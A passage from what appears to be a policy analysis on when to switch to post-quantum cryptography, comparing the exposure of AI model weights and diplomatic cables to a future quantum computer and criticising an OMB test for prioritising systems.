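| 2032 | 6% | All of it | 23 years' worth |
| 2035 | 0.1% | All of it | 20 years' worth |
| 2040 | About 0.0001% | 0.1% | 15 years' worth |

Switching in 2030 is earlier than general-purpose weights need if the quantum computer arrives in 2035 or later, but too late if it arrives in 2029, because the adversary could then read the models of 2030 as the developer sent them. The ministry loses at least 15 years of cables in every row of the table, so it would always benefit considerably from switching earlier.

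The years from 2031 to 2035 are the most dangerous for weights. NIST will still permit the old methods at the user's own risk, and a developer outside the federal rules could take that as permission to wait. If a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) appeared in 2032, that developer would be exposing its newest models while they still had their full value, possibly without knowing it.

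OMB's test for priority systems has a similar flaw when applied to weights. An ordinary model trained in 2026 fails the test because it won't be sensitive in 2030, while one trained in 2029 passes. A developer using the test today would give low priority to the network links that carry its weights, although the same links will carry the 2029 model. It would do better to ask what a link will carry when a CRQC could plausibly exist. Models with dangerous biological knowledge or memorised private records are an exception, since they may already pass the test.
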